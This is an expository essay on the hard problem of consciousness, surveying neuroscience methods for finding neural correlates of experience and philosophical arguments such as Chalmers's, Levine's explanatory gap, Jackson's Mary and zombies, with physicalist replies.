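# The hard problem of consciousness: whether neuroscience can address it, and what a scientific theory of subjective experience would need

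## What subjective experience is and how brain science studies it

The hard problem of consciousness is the question of why and how brain activity comes with subjective experience. It belongs to the philosophy of mind, but neuroscientists have also debated it since the 1990s, when laboratories began to look seriously for the brain activity that goes with conscious perception. Some neuroscientists expect brain research to answer the question eventually. Others think brain research alone cannot answer it, and some philosophers think the question rests on a mistake.

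Subjective experience is the inner side of mental life, such as how coffee tastes to the person drinking it. When someone takes a sip, molecules from the coffee reach receptors on the tongue and in the nose, which send signals to the brain. The brain's processing of those signals lets the drinker recognise the coffee, notice that it has sugar in it, and put the cup down if it is too hot. An investigator could in principle trace every step of this. But the bitterness the drinker tastes also has a quality that would be very hard to convey to someone who had never tasted anything bitter.

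### Defining experience

The usual way to identify subjective experience comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. His paper *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) held that an organism is conscious if and only if there is "something that it is like to be that ...". Nagel explained in a footnote that the phrase refers to how things are for the subject, not to what an experience resembles. His example was the bat, which usually finds its way by sonar. A person can imagine flying at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic, but this gives only an idea of what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does, not of what it is like for the bat.

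The word "consciousness" has other meanings too, and the philosopher Ned Block thought that mixing them up caused a good deal of bad reasoning. In *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness* (1995), he distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience in Nagel's sense. Block conceded that nobody can define it without circularity, and that the best one can do is point to it with synonyms and examples, such as smelling something or being in pain. A state is access-conscious when its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block did not make speech a requirement, so that chimpanzees and other animals without language could qualify.

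Experience and access normally go together. The coffee drinker feels the bitterness and can also mention it, or decide to add milk. This makes it easy to mistake the effects of one for the effects of the other, and Block's example was blindsight. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, typically have blind areas in their field of view. If an experimenter flashes a line in a blind area and asks what they saw, they answer "nothing". If the experimenter then tells them to guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal, some of them guess reliably. They have the information, but they cannot reason with it or act on it in the ordinary way. Several writers had concluded that the function of consciousness is to make information usable. Block objected that these patients lack both the experience of the line and access to the information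 about it. The missing access is enough to explain what they cannot do, so it would take a further argument to show that experience makes information usable. The same mistake is possible in any experiment in which people say what they saw, because they need access to say it.

Researchers distinguish the level of consciousness from its contents. The level concerns whether a person is conscious at all. A person who is awake is conscious, while a person in a coma or under deep anaesthesia normally is not. The contents are the particular experiences a conscious person has, such as the taste of the coffee or the sound of the spoon. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two are linked, since the overall state of the brain typically sets the conditions for any particular content to occur. Whether they are fully separable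 is still debated, according to *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025). Most experiments study the contents of perception, probably because these are easier to manipulate.

### The easy problems and the hard problem

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers divided the questions about consciousness into easy problems and a hard one. The easy problems are to explain how a creature tells stimuli apart, sorts them and reacts to them; how a cognitive system integrates information, reports its mental states, accesses its own internal states, focuses attention and deliberately controls behaviour; and how wakefulness differs from sleep. These all concern functions, by which Chalmers meant causal roles that a system might play in producing behaviour, whether or not anyone designed it for them. Explaining a function means specifying the mechanism that performs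 it. These problems are easy only by comparison, and Chalmers guessed that the details would probably take "a century or two of difficult empirical work". The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies the performance of these functions. Chalmers thought this question would remain open even after neuroscience had explained all of them.

Several of the easy problems, including reportability and internal access, fall under what Block called access. Chalmers proposed keeping the word "consciousness" for experience and using "awareness" for the functions, but this has not become standard. For example, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth use the two words interchangeably. Readers of the scientific literature therefore have to work out from context whether an author has explained experience or access.

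### Holding the stimulus fixed while the experience changes

Nobody can observe another person's taste of coffee, so experimenters depend heavily on reports. A report is any behaviour, such as speaking or pressing a button, that tells the experimenter what the subject experienced. In the standard design, which *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (2024) credits to the psychologist Bernard Baars, researchers present the same stimulus many times under conditions in which people perceive it only some of the time. They then sort the trials by the subjects' reports and compare the brain activity. If the same thing reached the eyes on both kinds of trial, the stimulus cannot account for the difference in activity.

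Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025), in *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, used three techniques of this kind. They recorded from neurons in four patients, in a region towards the back of the brain that responds to shapes and objects. In one technique, backward masking, a picture appeared for 16 milliseconds and then, after a variable gap, a patterned image appeared for 250 milliseconds. With a short gap, the patterned image tends to keep the viewer from seeing the picture. At gaps of 83 to 132 milliseconds, neurons at two of the recording sites fired more strongly to their preferred kind of picture when the patient had perceived it. A weakness of masking is that a longer gap changes the stimulus as well as making the picture more visible, so the researchers compared trials with similar gaps. Other laboratories now often use stimuli so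 faint that the same person detects them on some trials and misses them on others.

In flash suppression, one eye looks at a picture for a while, then a different picture suddenly appears in front of the other eye. The viewer sees only the new picture, although the old one is still there. Vanhoyland and colleagues showed a face to one eye and a place to the other, and could make either one visible by presenting it second. One neuron they recorded fired vigorously when the patient's perception switched to the face and stopped firing when it switched to the place. Of 36 selective neurons, 23 followed the patient's perception. However, 35 of the 36 responded more weakly than when the researchers actually replaced one picture with the other, which suggests that the unseen picture still had some effect.

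In binocular rivalry, each eye looks steadily at a different picture, and the viewer sees first one and then the other, even though neither picture changes. The patients pressed a button to report each switch. In three of the four sets of recordings with usable reports, the neurons' firing indicated which picture the patient would see next about 1.5 seconds before the press. The button presses can't show whether this activity preceded the experience or the patients were slow to press.

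Comparing trials on which people see a stimulus with trials on which they miss it also picks up differences other than experience. Stockart and colleagues list arousal, attention and expectation among the things that differ beforehand. Planning and making the report can add further differences afterwards. Much of the field's difficulty lies in separating the experience from what leads to it and what follows from it. Another limit bears more directly on the hard problem. Researchers have mostly compared perceiving something with not perceiving it, and Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth observe that they have done much less to explain how one experience differs from another. Researchers could learn what changes in the brain when a person notices a taste without learning why coffee tastes different from tea.

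### What the instruments measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly. Active brain tissue alters the blood flow around it, and the scanner detects the resulting shift in the ratio of oxygen-rich to oxygen-poor blood. The method covers the whole brain and is precise to a few millimetres, according to *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience* (2018). However, the signal is slow. *Brain-computer interface* (2026) gives a delay of three to six seconds between the start of neural activity and the peak of the signal, long enough for a subject to see a picture, think about it and press a button.

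Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields produced by the electrical activity of large groups of neurons. It tracks this activity millisecond by millisecond. It is less good at locating the activity, because different patterns inside the brain can produce the same readings outside the head, and because its sensors pick up relatively little from structures beneath the cortex. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp, is about as fast as MEG but locates activity less precisely.

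Electrodes inside the skull avoid much of this. Surgeons implant them in people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs, to find where the seizures start, and researchers can run experiments while the electrodes are in place. An ordinary contact picks up the combined activity of neurons across three to five millimetres of cortex, while microelectrodes can record single neurons. Stockart and colleagues estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio is ten to a hundred times higher than at the scalp. However, coverage is patchy because surgeons place the electrodes according to each patient's medical needs. The positions differ between patients and often miss much of the occipital and parietal regions at the back of the brain. Epilepsy may also have altered the patients' brains.

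### The neural correlate as a target

Researchers use these instruments mainly to look for the neural correlate of consciousness, the smallest set of brain events that is together sufficient for a given conscious experience. The definition specifies the smallest set because the whole brain is no doubt sufficient for the taste of coffee, but saying so explains very little. Requiring sufficiency makes the term stricter than the word "correlate" suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) notes that many things correlate with an experience in the everyday sense, including the brain's supply of oxygen and the later effects of the experience itself, but researchers are not looking for these. A correlate does not have to be necessary, because after an injury a brain may come to support the same kind of experience in a different way.

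The search owes its modern form to Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Crick and Koch (1990) complained that most work on the brain and the mind did not mention consciousness. They wanted to study neurons because they doubted that anyone could infer the inner workings of so complex a system just by varying its inputs and observing its outputs. At any moment, some active processes in the brain correlate with consciousness and others do not, and they thought experiments could determine where the relevant neurons are, what type they are, and whether there is anything special about their connections or firing. These questions do not require a definition of consciousness, which Crick and Koch considered premature. They started with vision, partly because it is fairly similar in humans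 and other higher primates, and tentatively assumed that other forms of consciousness depend on the same mechanism or a few similar ones.

Crick and Koch set the felt quality of experience aside for the time being. In a 1992 interview that Chalmers quotes, Koch gave the example of a person looking at a cup of cappuccino, who can say that there is liquid in it and can reach out and take it. Koch called this awareness and proposed to study it, while granting that subjective feelings might have no scientific solution. In their 1990 paper, he and Crick were a little more hopeful. They thought that the exact neural correlate of seeing red might one day help to make it plausible that two people see red alike. The mechanism they proposed, a rhythmic firing of neurons at roughly 40 to 70 cycles per second, has since fallen out of favour, but researchers have continued to look for correlates.

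Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth cite a recent review that counted over 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, though only a handful have had much influence on experiments. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), information becomes conscious when a brain-wide network broadcasts it to many specialised processes. In higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state. In recurrent processing theory, local feedback signalling within sensory cortex is enough for experience. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies an experience with the causal structure of a system that does not reduce to its parts. In *Integrated information theory*, Tononi, Boly and colleagues derive the theory from what they take to be the essential features of experience. Predictive processing describes the brain as constantly predicting the causes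 of its sensory signals and correcting its errors, and its supporters try to explain experiences in terms of those predictions.

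## The argument that explaining brain functions leaves experience unexplained

The philosopher David Chalmers did more than name the hard problem. His 1995 paper also argued that the ordinary methods of neuroscience could not solve it, however much researchers learned about the brain. The argument turns on what it takes to explain something, and hardly at all on what anyone has found out about neurons. It has four steps:

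1. To explain how a system performs a function, it is enough to specify a mechanism that performs it.
2. Neuroscience, like the rest of physical science, explains structures and functions: how parts fit together, how they change over time and what they cause. From facts about structure and dynamics, only more facts about structure and dynamics follow.
3. The concept of experience is not the concept of a function. Someone who knows exactly how a brain sorts, combines and reports information can still ask why any of this feels like something, without misunderstanding the words.
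4. So an account of the brain's structures and functions leaves open the question of why experience accompanies them.

Chalmers thought that even after someone explains the brain's functions, it is still reasonable to ask why experience accompanies them. He contrasted this with the gene. Biologists found that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Someone who accepts this but complains that nobody has explained how DNA manages to be a gene has misunderstood the word, because a gene is just whatever does that job. Chalmers thought the same held for learning and for life, where even the vitalists had doubted only that physical mechanisms could perform the functions.

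The argument depends mostly on the third step. Here Chalmers denied that anyone could know in advance that explaining a given function would also explain experience. He allowed that experience might play an important part in cognition, and that studying some function might one day lead to the insight that explains it. Later in the same paper he made the stronger claim that no purely physical account could explain experience. That claim also requires the second step to hold for every physical science people might develop.

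Twenty-six commentaries followed, and Chalmers replied to them in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997). The philosopher Daniel Dennett had rejected the third step outright. He reported that when he examined his own mind, he found nothing that needed explaining except reactions and abilities. Chalmers conceded that his arguments assumed that experience exists as something distinct from any function. But he thought Dennett had the burden of proof, since most people in informal surveys agreed that something more than functions needs explaining. Their agreement makes the third step a natural place to start but can't establish that it is true, and illusionists think that people are wrong about this.

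### Oscillations and the workspace

Chalmers applied the argument to two theories. One was Crick and Koch's proposal about rhythmic firing in the cortex, which he put at 35 to 75 hertz (cycles per second). The rhythm was supposed to help explain binding, which is how the brain keeps track of which colour and shape belong to the same object when different groups of neurons register them. If those groups fire at the same frequency and in step, later processes could treat their information as being about one object. Crick and Koch also suggested that the oscillations activate working memory, which holds information briefly while the brain uses it.

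Chalmers supposed that all the details of Crick and Koch's theory could be worked out. The finished theory would explain how the brain binds and stores information, but not why a person experiences it. Crick and Koch had assumed a connection between binding and experience, so their theory could not explain that connection. Anyone who knew why binding and storage are accompanied by experience would already have solved the hard problem, and the oscillations would only explain how brains do the binding.

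The other theory was Baars's global workspace, the forerunner of GNWT. Chalmers likened the workspace to a blackboard that all the brain's specialised processes can read. The model explains the difference between information that a person can report and reason with and information that is available to only one process. A supporter could say that a person experiences what is on the blackboard because it is globally accessible, but Chalmers found nothing in the theory to explain why global accessibility should give rise to experience.

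Chalmers expected more exotic proposals to leave experience unexplained too. Some writers had appealed to chaotic dynamics, others to quantum mechanics or to forms of thought that no algorithm could carry out. Each might explain something about how the brain works, such as how it makes random choices, but one can still ask why the process should be felt.

The two cases show that neither theory explains why there is experience, but they are weaker evidence that such an explanation is needed. A supporter of the workspace theory can say that being conscious of something is the same thing as having it globally accessible, so there is no connection left to explain. Chalmers would reply that accessibility and experience are different concepts, which returns the dispute to the third step.

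### What has happened to gamma oscillations

The rhythms that interested Crick and Koch fall within the gamma band, which starts at about 30 hertz and has no agreed upper limit. The early evidence was encouraging and, according to *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness*, helped revive the scientific study of consciousness. In one experiment on binocular rivalry in cats, gamma synchrony tracked which of the two images the animal perceived.

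Later results make it hard to maintain that gamma synchrony has a special link with consciousness. It accompanies memory encoding, face recognition and other processes, and *Is gamma band synchrony sufficient and necessary for consciousness?* concludes that it seems to be a generic process in most if not all higher cognition. It also occurs when people are unconscious or much less conscious. The evidence from sleep is contradictory. *Reduction in cortical gamma synchrony during depolarized state of slow wave activity* cites some recordings in which gamma power was lowest in slow-wave sleep, the deep stage in which people report little experience, and others in which it was highest in that stage. Recordings from the surface of monkeys' brains, described in *Large-Scale Information Flow in Conscious and Unconscious States*, suggest that gamma activity is more uniformly synchronised across the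 cortex under anaesthesia than in waking.

Some of the counterexamples are weaker than they look. Gamma power stays high under the anaesthetic ketamine, but *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* suggests that this may be because ketamine leaves some inner awareness intact. Most studies find that gamma power falls under propofol, another anaesthetic, but one found a rise between 25 and 40 hertz. The conflict might be due to differences in the depth of anaesthesia or to muscle activity contaminating the EEG signal. So gamma oscillations may still contribute to experience. But a neural correlate has to be sufficient for an experience, and gamma activity in general does not appear to be.

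None of this damages or supports Chalmers's argument, because he had granted for the sake of argument that the oscillations would do everything Crick and Koch hoped. If the hypothesis had succeeded, he would still have asked why the oscillations were accompanied by experience. He said that further neuroscience would not affect his basic point. Experimental results therefore cannot count against the argument or make up for a weakness in its third step. Chalmers also raised in passing the separate empirical question of whether binding takes place in unconscious processing too, which is much closer to the reason gamma oscillations lost their special status.

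### Five ways of dealing with the problem

Chalmers complained that researchers often began by describing the mystery of experience and ended by explaining something else, such as how people report their mental states. He wanted them to state which of five strategies they were using.

Some researchers set experience aside and study an easier problem. Chalmers had no objection to this, as long as nobody mistook the result for a theory of experience. Others deny that there is anything to explain beyond the functions, which he thought avoided the question. A third group claims to explain experience in full. He found that they usually described some information processing at length and then introduced experience at the end, without explaining how the processing produced it.

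Chalmers was more sympathetic to attempts to explain the structure of experience. An account of how the visual system tells colours apart might explain why orange looks closer to red than to blue, but it would take for granted that colours look like anything at all. The remaining strategy is to find the brain processes from which experience arises. Chalmers called this reasonable but incomplete, since it would identify those processes without explaining why experience arises from them.

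The search for neural correlates belongs under this last heading, and it has proved difficult. Stockart and colleagues report that after more than thirty years researchers have not agreed on whether the correlates include prefrontal regions, at the front of the brain. Chalmers's complaint is that even if they did agree, experience would still be unexplained.

### The explanatory gap

Chalmers also drew on three arguments that other philosophers had developed in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) described all three as starting from a gap in what people can know, conceive or explain, and inferring from it a gap in what exists. If nobody can explain experience in physical terms, neuroscience has a problem whatever experience turns out to be. But the arguments count against physicalism, the view that everything is physical or wholly fixed by the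 physical, only if the inference to a gap in what exists is sound.

In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) introduced the term "explanatory gap" and defended only the claim about explanation. Levine compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres. C-fibres are a kind of nerve fibre, used in this literature to stand for whatever the physical basis of pain really is. Both statements can seem as if they might have been false. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained why this is so for heat. People who try to imagine heat without moving molecules are really imagining something else that feels hot and makes the mercury rise in a thermometer. This explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain could not be the firing of C-fibres.

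Levine thought this went too far, since something can seem possible without being possible. But he thought Kripke had noticed something important. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules do everything that people associate with heat, and the ordinary notion of heat included nothing more. The firing of C-fibres may similarly explain how an injury makes someone flinch and avoid whatever caused it, but it does not explain why pain feels the way it does.

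If explaining brain functions leaves experience unexplained, it is also hard to identify the physical basis of pain. Levine imagined aliens who behave just as people in pain do but have a hydraulic nervous system, in which valves open where human C-fibres would fire. Evidence from humans can't settle whether pain is only the firing of C-fibres or whether it can also be the opening of valves. If scientists knew why the firing of C-fibres hurts, they could check whether the same explanation applied to the valves. To decide the question, the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had proposed that if the firing of C-fibres alone explains the effects of pain in human beings, the valves have no place in an account of human pain. Levine replied that this assumes that the feel of pain follows from its effects, which was the point in dispute.

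Levine also raised a serious objection to his own view. Physicists have not derived the gravitational constant from any deeper law, and he was content to accept it as a brute fact, so the link between C-fibres and pain could perhaps be accepted in the same way. He replied that consciousness appears only in highly organised physical systems, and that a brute fact would be odd at that level. He admitted that this reply was incomplete because he had no general account of what makes a phenomenon intelligible. Other physicalists accept the gap and attribute it to the concepts people use to think about their own experiences. Levine has since moved away from physicalism, according to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*.

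### Mary in the black-and-white room

Frank Jackson published the best-known of the three arguments in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and has never seen a colour. She has learned from a black-and-white screen everything physical there is to know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* quotes Jackson's list, which covers completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, together with all the causal facts that follow from them, "including of course functional roles". One day she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something. The argument is then:

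1. Before her release, Mary knows all the physical facts.
2. She does not know all the facts, because she does not know what it is like to see red.
3. So there are facts that are not physical facts.

Mary's knowledge includes functional roles, so her case bears directly on Chalmers's third step. If she knows every function that colour vision performs and still does not know what red looks like, then knowing the functions is not enough to know what the experience is like.

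The most direct reply is that Mary doesn't learn any fact. The philosopher David Lewis held that she instead gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red. A person can read everything ever written about swimming and still not be able to swim, and nobody concludes that there are non-physical facts about swimming. Lewis's account is surely right about part of what changes for Mary, but it is less clear that it covers everything. She might also wonder whether red looks to her friends the way it now looks to her, and that seems to be a question about her friends' experience, not about her abilities.

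Jackson later decided that the argument fails, for a different reason. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he started from how people come to have opinions about their experiences. Seeing red leaves a memory trace, which sustains a person's knowledge of what red is like. A false memory trace would do just as well, so Jackson now thought that a person could know what red is like without having seen it. He proposed a rough rule that an opinion should not go beyond what the best theory of its causes requires. What happens to Mary when she sees red has purely physical causes, so by this rule she should not conclude that she has learned anything non-physical.

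Jackson suggested that it seems obvious that Mary learns a new fact when she first sees red because experience delivers an unusual kind of information unusually quickly. To find out whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year, a visitor has to collect facts from many places and compare them. Jackson came to favour the view that seeing red also provides information about complicated relations, in this case among events inside the perceiver, but provides it all at once. It therefore feels like information about a simple, intrinsic property. No physical property of that kind fits, so Mary takes it to be something nonphysical.

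People who think that non-physical experiences act on the brain will reject Jackson's premise about causes, but for everyone else it is a strong reason to think that the argument about Mary goes wrong somewhere. Jackson now holds that a good enough reasoner could deduce what red looks like from the physical facts, but he does not carry out any part of the deduction. So someone can accept his change of mind about physicalism and still think that neuroscientists have no idea how to tell Mary what she is missing.

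### Zombies

A zombie, in philosophy, is a creature physically identical to a conscious person, down to the last molecule, that has no experience at all. It behaves exactly as the person does, and if the person writes papers about consciousness, so does the zombie. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist, and most people who use the example think that the laws of nature rule them out. The argument needs only that they could have existed in some other possible world:

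1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, experience is something over and above the physical.
4. So experience is something over and above the physical.

Kripke's image of God creating the physical universe helps explain the third premise. A physicalist has to say that once God had put every particle in its place, everything was settled, including who would feel what. If a zombie world is possible, God had to do something further to give anyone experiences.

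The argument depends heavily on what "conceivable" means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* explains, people who know little geometry can conceive, in a loose sense, that the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter is a rational number, even though this is impossible. In this loose sense, the first premise is easy to accept but the second is false. The argument therefore needs a stricter sense, in which something is conceivable only if no amount of reasoning could rule it out without further observation.

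It is not obvious that zombies are conceivable in this sense. Chalmers supported the premise with another imaginary case, in which a crowd of tiny people with phones takes over the work of someone's neurons, one person to each neuron. It seems at least an open question whether this system would feel anything. If it is open, Chalmers saw no reason why it should be settled when neurons do the same work. Dennett responded that people who claim to imagine zombies have not imagined them thoroughly enough, because they picture something that behaves like a person but leave out most of the internal processing that a physical duplicate would have to share.

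Another objection concerns how people know about their own experiences. In a zombie world, physical causes account for everything that physical things do, including every remark about pain. If adding experience to that world would make it like ours, then experience appears to make no difference to what anyone here says or does, and it is puzzling how anyone could know or talk about it. Chalmers answered that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, and that this acquaintance does not depend on cause and effect. Anyone who accepts this answer also has to accept that people would say exactly the same things about their experiences if they had none.

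Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. Water is H₂O, and if Kripke is right, it could not have been anything else. Yet no one could have discovered this without observation, so water that is not H₂O seems to be both conceivable and impossible. Experience may likewise be identical to some brain process, which would make zombies impossible even though no one can discover this by reasoning alone.

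Chalmers replied that people in the water case are imagining something possible but misdescribing it. They are imagining a world where some other liquid fills the lakes and comes out of the taps. That world is possible, so conceivability has not misled them. Nothing corresponds to the other liquid in the case of experience, because a state that feels like pain is pain. Chalmers did allow physicalists one reply, which is that physics may describe only what matter does, and matter may have a further inner nature that zombies would lack. A physicalist who gives this reply has to accept that physics leaves out something essential to experience.

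One objection applies the zombie argument's reasoning to anti-zombies, creatures physically just like us that are conscious purely because of their physical make-up. Anti-zombies also seem conceivable, so if whatever is conceivable is possible, they are possible too. But zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible, because if the physical facts are enough to make a creature conscious, an exact physical copy of it cannot be a zombie. According to the encyclopedia, Chalmers's best reply is to deny that anti-zombies are conceivable, but that looks hard to do without giving critics grounds to say the same about zombies. At the least, the objection suggests that people are poor judges of what is conceivable in this area, and the zombie argument has no starting point other than such judgements.

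### Three conclusions about neuroscience

People draw at least three conclusions from this, which require different premises. The most modest is that present-day neuroscience does not explain why there is experience. Supporting it only requires examining the existing theories, as Chalmers did with those of Crick and Koch and of Baars, and finding that none explains this. It does not require the premise that experience and function are different in principle. In his 2002 survey, Chalmers describes physicalists who accept that there is a deep gap at present but expect it to close.

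The more ambitious conclusion is that no account of functions could ever explain experience. This requires the third step of Chalmers's argument to be true, not just plausible given current knowledge. Extending the conclusion to all of physical science also requires the claim that physics and neuroscience describe only structure and function. Even then, science would not have to give up on explaining experience, and Chalmers himself proposed a theory in which experience is a basic feature of the world. Concluding that physicalism is false would require the further premise that whatever lacks a physical explanation is not physical, which Levine rejected.

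Two papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions from the difference between first-person and third-person points of view. Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, calls the hard problem a category error, because scientific findings must be open to any observer, while an experience is how things are for one subject. A science of experience would therefore be as misguided as a science of the meaning of life. Love thinks researchers can still study neural correlates and anaesthesia, just as they could survey what people find meaningful. But on this view, better instruments will not help with the hard problem, and neither will Chalmers's proposed laws linking brain processes to experience, since no one could test them from the outside.

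This claim goes further than Chalmers's, and the argument for it is weaker. The requirement that scientists check their results in public is a rule about method. It does not by itself prevent them from explaining something private, any more than it prevents them from explaining why someone is having a particular dream. To show that such explanations always leave out the experience, Love also needs something like Chalmers's third step.

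DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, use the zombie case to argue that experience looks like an unexplained addition to the functions that evolution favours. In List's example of looking at a computer screen, "List is seeing a beige screen" is true for everybody, while "I am seeing a beige screen" is true only from List's point of view. They suggest that reality may contain facts of this second, first-personal kind. A description of the world from no particular point of view would miss such facts even if it included non-physical properties, so their argument applies to more than physicalism. They acknowledge that most philosophers would disagree, treating the two sentences as different ways of stating one fact. If those philosophers are right, the example shows something about language and thought and poses no difficulty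 for science.

The third conclusion is that an explanation exists but human beings cannot grasp it. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), called this cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't produce a concept of that property. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn was sure that some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness, because the alternative was to believe in miracles. He argued that the two ways of looking for that property, introspection and studying the brain, were both bound to fail.

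Introspection shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. It also limits what they can conceive. A person blind from birth cannot form the concept of how red looks, and nobody knows what it is like to be Nagel's bat. A theory of how brains in general give rise to experience would have to cover bats, so McGinn thought that people could not fully understand it. Shermer (2026), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is an Insoluble One*, similarly emphasizes that a person would have to become a dolphin to know what it is like to be one, and would then no longer be a person wondering about it. Shermer concludes that the hard problem is logically impossible to solve. But knowing what it is like to be a dolphin is different from knowing why activity in a human brain comes with human experience, and the second does not require becoming a dolphin.

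As for studying the brain, McGinn pointed out that the senses present things in space, and he could think of no spatial property that would explain why a brain is conscious. Scientists can form ideas of things they cannot perceive, as they did with molecules by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. But they introduce such ideas to explain what they observe, and McGinn argued that to explain observations of a brain, they need only mention more physical properties. They would therefore have no occasion to think of the property that explains consciousness.

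McGinn's conclusion requires that the explanation exists and that humans cannot reach it by any route. The second requirement is hard to establish. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) objects that being unable to make intuitive sense of an answer is not the same as being unable to reach it. McGinn had considered a version of this worry, that people might already have the explanation and merely find it unsatisfying, but he did not think it accounted for how deep the mystery seems. His treatment of brain research also has a gap. He argued that no one could find the property through empirical study of the brain alone, but consciousness researchers also compare brain activity with what people report experiencing, so the facts they are trying to explain include experience from the start.

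## The view that brain science can close the gap

Physicalists who expect neuroscience to explain experience often compare the problem with that of explaining life. Vitalists thought that ordinary matter could not account for living things, so organisms had to contain something extra, such as a vital force. Biologists gradually worked out how cells obtain energy, how tissues repair themselves and how DNA passes on hereditary information, until nothing was left for a vital force to explain. No single experiment proved the vitalists wrong, and these physicalists expect the hard problem to fade in the same gradual way.

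### The comparison with life

The philosopher Patricia Churchland doubted that the hard problem differs in principle from the easy ones. Attending to something has a felt side, for example, and much about attention is still poorly understood, although it is supposed to be an easy problem. Her advice, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was "Learn the science, do the science, and see what happens". Paul Churchland imagined a nineteenth-century philosopher worrying about a hard problem of light, and Dennett imagined a vitalist with a hard problem of life. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a similar comparison. According to *The Real Problem*, a sympathetic review of Seth's book *Being You*, philosophers of consciousness have mistaken their own confusion for a fundamental mystery, just as earlier philosophers did with life.

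Chalmers replied that the vitalists had asked only how a merely physical system could perform functions such as reproducing or adapting to its surroundings, not why life accompanied those functions. He thought it was no accident that Dennett had to invent a vitalist who asked the second question. He argued similarly that physics explains what heat does but not why hot things feel hot. Physicists could reasonably leave that question to a later theory of consciousness, but a theory of consciousness must address it.

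Paul Churchland imagined a philosopher who could conceive of a universe physically just like ours in which everything is dark. Chalmers pointed out that this makes sense only if light travels as usual in that universe but nobody experiences seeing, so the example is persuasive only because it is about experience.

Chalmers's reply seems right, though limited. If functions were all that anyone wanted explained about life, the success of biology cannot show that explaining functions is enough for experience. An optimist can answer that this was less obvious at the time. Life and heat may look like functional notions today partly because scientists explained the functions and people stopped expecting anything more. The notion of experience might change in the same way. Chalmers thought that anyone who relies on a future conceptual revolution has conceded that the problem is very hard, which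 is fair, but does not mean that the problem has no solution.

Chalmers separated the easy problems from the hard one by asking whether they concern functions. In *The Problem of Hard and Easy Problems*, Baetu (2023) objected that biologists also explain things that have no function in Chalmers's sense. For example, when ultraviolet light inflames the skin, more blood flows to it and turns it red. The redness itself very probably causes nothing further in the body, but the increased blood flow explains it. Experience could likewise lack a function and still have a mechanism that explains it.

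This is a good objection to using functions as the dividing line, but Chalmers can fall back on his broader claim that physical science explains structure and dynamics. Anyone who knew enough about blood and light could work out that sunburnt skin would reflect light differently, whereas nobody can yet explain in the same way why sunburn hurts.

### If pain is a brain process

Other physicalists grant that experience and function are different concepts. Suppose neuroscientists found that people are in pain exactly when a certain process takes place in their brains. The simplest hypothesis might be that pain is that process, as water is H₂O. The process would then not produce pain as something separate, so there would be no question of why it does. The philosopher David Papineau held that identities need no explanation, and gave the example of Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens. A biographer can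 explain why Clemens took a pen name, but does not have to explain why he and Twain were always in the same place, since they were the same person.

The evidence for this view consists mainly of correlations. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is a Soluble One* (Whittenberger, 2026) cites the effects of brain damage, alcohol and psychedelic drugs, and the brain waves that accompany sleep and dreams. Whittenberger thinks these make it impossible to take non-material accounts of the mind seriously. They are hard to reconcile with a mind that works independently of the brain, but Chalmers expects the same correlations because he thinks laws of nature link brain processes to experience. Experiments may not decide between his view and the view that experiences are brain processes either. If destroying a process in the brain ends a pain, that could be because the process caused the pain or because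 it was the pain. The case for identifying experiences with brain processes therefore rests largely on the simplicity of that view.

Chalmers objected that scientists must derive identities from other facts rather than simply assume them. In his example, anyone who knows what DNA does can work out that stretches of it are genes. The same goes for water and H₂O, and in principle even for Twain and Clemens. Nobody can derive the identity of pain with a brain process in this way, so it would have to be a brute fact. Chalmers argued that the only other brute links in nature are fundamental laws. In his view, people who posit such an identity have accepted a law much like the ones he proposes, under another name.

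U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart, who first defended the identity theory in the 1950s, avoided this by proposing that having an orange sensation just means being in the sort of state that orange things cause. Brain research could then show which state that is. But their proposal treats the concept of an experience as the concept of a causal role, and the physicalists who posit a brute identity have already agreed that the two concepts are different.

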